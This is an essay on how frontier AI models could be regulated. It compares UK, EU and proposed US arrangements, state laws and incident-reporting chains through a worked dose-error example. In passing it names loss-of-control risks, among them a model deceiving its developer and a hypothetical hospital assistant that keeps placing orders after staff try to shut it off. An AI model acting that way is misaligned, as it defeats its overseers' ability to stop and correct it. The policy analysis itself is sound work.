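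The developer is also likely to discover the ability first, but it has a reason not to look. If it built the best hacking system it could around its own model and the system worked, it would have to admit that it was releasing a tool for hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests and use them as an early warning. Although they criticize the idea that safety lies in the model, they provide one of the better arguments for having outsiders examine models.

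No sector regulator could take on this job without a large extension of its powers. The banking regulator would see attacks on banks, and the health regulator attacks on hospitals, only after the damage had begun, and neither could make the developer delay a release. An overseer that learned of the ability early could warn all the possible victims at once. If hospitals need ten weeks to repair a common flaw, a warning twelve weeks before release lets them finish in time, while a warning on the day of release gives criminals ten weeks to attack.

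The case for a model-level overseer is therefore stronger for a model's ability to break into networks than for a wrong dose or a leaked letter. Hospitals and banks can block most of the harm from those errors themselves, under regulators that already supervise them. Advocates of an overseer would do better to start with dangers that no hospital or bank can control. But an overseer created for those dangers might be staffed with specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons and have no one who could judge whether 50 milligrams of a drug is too much for a child.

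## Ways of dividing the work

Governments have tried or considered at least four ways of combining expertise in frontier models with expertise in medicine or banking.

| | Sector regulators with central support (UK) | Model-level overseer beside sector regulators (EU) | Industry-funded body under public supervision | Approval before release, on the FDA's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | Each regulator for its own industry | EU law, with the AI Office for models and national authorities for products | The body itself | The overseer |
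| Who sees inside the model | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The AI Office | The body's testers, shortly before release | The overseer, before release |
| Who can order a change | The sector regulator, for products only | The AI Office for models, national authorities for products | Nobody at first; later the body could keep a model off the market | The overseer, by refusing approval |
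| How findings reach sector regulators | Voluntary cooperation | Requests and meetings between authorities | Undecided | Published decisions, if the overseer copies the FDA |
| Whether it covers ordinary wrong doses and leaks | Yes, in products | Mostly in products | Probably not | Only if the overseer tests for them |

### Sector regulators with central support

The British government published five principles for AI in 2023, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own industries. This arrangement works well for ordinary errors. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can act on a faulty device even if the fault endangers only a few patients, and the financial regulator, the FCA, can act against a bank that sends customers the wrong loan terms. But neither can order the developer to retrain the model behind the product.

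The AI Security Institute can't do so either. The government renamed it in February 2025 and directed it towards security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, so a wrong dose is not its main concern.

Regulators choose whether to share what they learn. The MHRA is not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where the FCA discusses AI with three other regulators. If the MHRA traced a series of wrong doses to a popular model, it could tell the FCA, but there is no standing arrangement for doing so. Adding the MHRA to the forum would be a cheap improvement.

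### The European Union's split

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most products built on them. Of the two, only the national authority can take a vendor's diagnostic tool off the market, and only the AI Office can order the developer to change the model inside it.

There is an exception for companies that make both the model and the product that runs on it. OpenAI develops ChatGPT and its underlying model, so the AI Office supervises the two together. The AI Office would handle the error if ChatGPT gave a parent a wrong dose, but a national authority would handle it if a hospital got the same wrong dose from a vendor's product.

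Sector regulators keep much of their role. For AI that banks use in high-risk ways, such as deciding who gets a loan, the Act normally makes the national financial supervisor the enforcing authority. The Act does not list drafting letters as a high-risk use. Many AI medical devices are high-risk, and their makers will have to show that they are suitably accurate. That duty was due to apply to devices in August 2027 at the earliest, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it by another year. Until it applies, these devices are governed mainly by the EU's older rules on medical devices.

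The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

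Whether a tendency to give wrong doses is a systemic risk could be disputed. The Act's definition mentions harm to public health that can spread widely through the products built on a model, which fits a fault that reaches thousands of hospitals. But the risk must also be specific to the most capable models, and small models get doses wrong too. The voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed names four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hallucination and data leakage are not among them, though developers must also look for other systemic risks.

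The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and include requesting a model's source code. But developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so if a hospital's product runs on one of these models, the Office may have to wait until then to enforce the rules.

Europe already had regulators that handle leaks of personal data in every industry. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority could act without a bank or hospital being involved. An account number in a stranger's letter is also personal data, so a data protection authority could pursue that leak whether it began with the bank, the vendor or the developer.

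### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no body like the AI Office with power over developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals to create one that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

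The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft. That draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

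The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, gives larger developers more duties. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
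| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The licensed verifier would be a private organisation, independent of the AI industry, with the skill to examine training. The government would require very large developers to give it the unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems that it reasonably needs. This is one answer to premise 5, that existing agencies lack the access and skill to examine training.

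But the verifier's job is to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk far enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. If a model seriously injured 60 children on the same day by giving them ten times the right dose, the harm would pass the threshold for injuries but meet none of these other conditions, so the verifier would not be looking for errors of this kind.

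The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on new findings. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The FDA could presumably still act against an unsafe medical device, because it would be acting for a different reason.

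Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, but the November version sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

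The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

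Liability rules could matter to a hospital even if evaluators never test the model on doses, but how much depends on the rules' final wording. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network has plainly acted against a third party. It is less clear that a model has done so when it gives a doctor the wrong dose and the doctor prescribes it.

The third proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Schiff announced it on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, describing it as a way to oversee "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

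### A body paid for by the industry

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

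Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. These details come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July by three specialists, two of them former government AI officials. No decision to adopt the plan is publicly known. The three bills before Congress would rely on the Commerce Department instead.

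The Council's specialists think the model could work but worry about who pays. They compare it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA addresses this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board. Even so, the public members' interests can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

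That problem would be worse in frontier AI, because very few companies train frontier models, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If five developers paid equal shares and one withdrew over a bad test result, the body would lose a fifth of its budget. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but the body would need to be backed by law from the start.

Without a right of access, the body could evaluate only what companies chose to show it. But if it had access to every leading developer's unreleased models, it would become an attractive target for spies. It would also have to hire most of its testers away from the private sector.

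The Council's specialists would have the AI industry pay for testing equipment that every evaluator could use. No money from AI companies would go towards defining what counts as "safe" or "tested".

That protects the standards from company influence but doesn't determine what they should cover. The specialists warn that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and doesn't examine concerns such as privacy. The tests in Hassabis's proposal are open to that criticism. A model could pass all of them and still reproduce account numbers from its training data, and a hospital might take the pass to mean that the model was fit for use with patients.

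### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had earlier proposed compulsory testing before sale, run by the Department of Energy (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

The US government already does something similar without a statute. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalising a practice of government approval. Yet the review before release under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. In August Sen. Mark Warner (2026) and four other Democratic senators, including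 Schiff, complained that oversight was unpredictable and that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were unclear. A licence with published criteria would address much of that complaint.

Copying the FDA would be harder than it may seem, because the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions. A company that tests a drug for migraine cannot market it for epilepsy on the same evidence. A foundation model has no such list of uses. A regulator could test the model for a few extreme dangers and then approve it for everything, or it could approve each use separately.

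Approving a model separately for each use would cover errors such as a wrong dose, but it would require a lot of testing. If the overseer picked 50 sensitive uses, from children's doses to loan terms, and wanted to rule out error rates above 1 in 10,000 in each, it would need about 30,000 questions per use. Every version of the model would have to answer about 1.5 million questions, and the overseer would need reliable answers to mark them against. The health regulator would be better at writing the questions on doses, so the overseer would end up sharing the work anyway.

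Frequent updates add to the difficulty. If a developer changes its model every six weeks and each review takes 30 days, a version will be waiting for approval about 70 per cent of the time.

The most useful part of the FDA's system for hospitals may be the reporting it requires after approval. A drug maker must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of even one serious and unexpected reaction. The FRONTIER Act sets a higher threshold for incident reports, which start at catastrophe, theft of a model or loss of control. An overseer that copied the FDA's licences but not its reports on individual patients would miss the faults that doctors notice first.

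### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws. The federal government has opposed such laws, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across state and foreign rules that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Office may pass a report to other state agencies but doesn't have to. The law's definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's, so an ordinary wrong dose or leaked letter would not count.

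New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The law creates its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. A bank examiner may therefore work in the same department as the people who receive reports from OpenAI or Google. This makes it much easier for those people to warn the examiner informally, though the reports concern extreme risks.

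Illinois's law, SB 315, is similar. Rep. Trahan lists it with the other two as the closely related state laws that the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace. That version would have let only the federal government regulate outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk.

California may soon add to its law. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 the state released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

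### From a hospital to a bank in the EU

Suppose an update to a foundation model makes it occasionally drop decimal points when it copies figures from a table. A hospital's AI assistant built on the model changes a dose from 5.0 milligrams to 50, and a nurse notices the error before the patient takes it. At a bank in the same country, another vendor's product built on the model changes an interest rate from 4.5 per cent to 45 in a letter to a customer, and nobody has noticed that error yet.

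| Step in the EU | Where the report could stop |
|---|---|
| The nurse tells the hospital, which tells the vendor | The nurse corrects the dose and assumes that a colleague mistyped it |
| The vendor reports to the national authority for medical devices | The vendor sells the product as a note-taking tool and does not treat it as a device |
| The vendor or the authority traces the fault to the model and tells the AI Office | The vendor goes back to the old version of the model and closes the case |
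| The AI Office asks the developer about the update | The Office decides that the fault is neither a breach of the Act nor a systemic risk |
| The AI Office tells the national financial supervisor | No rule requires it to |

The device authority has a good chance of hearing about the dose if the product is a device. The EU's rules on medical devices require manufacturers to report incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm, generally within 15 days, so it doesn't matter that the nurse caught the mistake.

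The AI Act sets a higher threshold for reporting by the developer. Under the Act, a serious incident must lead to actual harm, such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. Because the alert nurse prevented harm, the developer could know about the lost decimal points and have no incident to report to the AI Office. The AI Office would then learn of the near miss only if the vendor or the device authority passed it on.

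The vendor can complain to the AI Office only if it alleges that the developer broke the Act, and a model's arithmetic errors are not obviously a breach. The device authority has a stronger formal route. If it can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. But the Act's main duties for medical devices are not yet in force, so in 2026 the authority would have to rely mostly on general cooperation.

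The last step is the weakest because the AI Office has no duty to warn the financial supervisor, and confidentiality rules may make it cautious about doing so. An official might mention the fault at the European AI Board or in its working groups, where national authorities and the AI Office meet. A financial supervisor that enforces the Act for banks may have someone there. If that supervisor learns something relevant to the safety of a large eurozone bank, it must inform the European Central Bank without delay.

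If each of the five steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the financial supervisor will hear about roughly one such fault in six. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it will hear about roughly six in ten. These percentages are invented, but they show why a single duty to pass on warnings would help less than expected if hospitals and vendors still treated such errors as typing mistakes.

### The same fault under the FRONTIER Act

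In the United States, news of the fault would probably not travel as far. If the hospital's assistant only drafts notes for doctors, it may be exempt from the FDA's device rules, and its vendor would have no duty to report the wrong dose. If it is a device, the manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The FDA might then learn of the lost decimal point, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the FDA no specific role in passing that news to the Commerce Department.

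The hospital could write directly to the department through a confidential channel that the bill would create for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Officials would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from a hospital. The lost decimal point would not qualify as a critical safety incident, which the bill defines as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

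Suppose instead that the hospital's assistant can place orders by itself and keeps placing them after staff try to shut it off. If this counts as loss of control, the developer has 72 hours to report it, even if no patient has been harmed. The report would now go to the Commerce Department, whose officials would have to study it.

The report might still not reach a bank regulator. The bill tells officials to restrict access to people with "a specific need to know". State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports, and Congress and the president would get an anonymised annual summary from January 2028. The bill does not name the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, as a recipient. An official might well decide that the OCC needs to know, but the bill does not require anyone to consider whether it does. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended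 the model, the OCC would find out when the AI assistants used by its banks stopped working.

Other American plans send reports upwards. A House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days and the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has assigned one of its members, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Congress can respond to a failure by changing the law, whereas a bank examiner could have the letters checked the same afternoon.

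Word of the decimal-point fault would probably get from the hospital to the bank fastest through the companies. The hospital's vendor tells the developer, the developer warns everyone who builds on the model, and the bank's vendor warns the bank. An examiner who follows the OCC's new framework might then ask about it. This works if the developer believes the hospital's vendor and is willing to tell all its customers about an embarrassing fault.

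A regulator that wanted to send the warning itself would need to know who uses the model. The FRONTIER Act would create a register of large developers, but the required entries cover their owners, offices and contact details, not the hospitals, banks or vendors that use each model.
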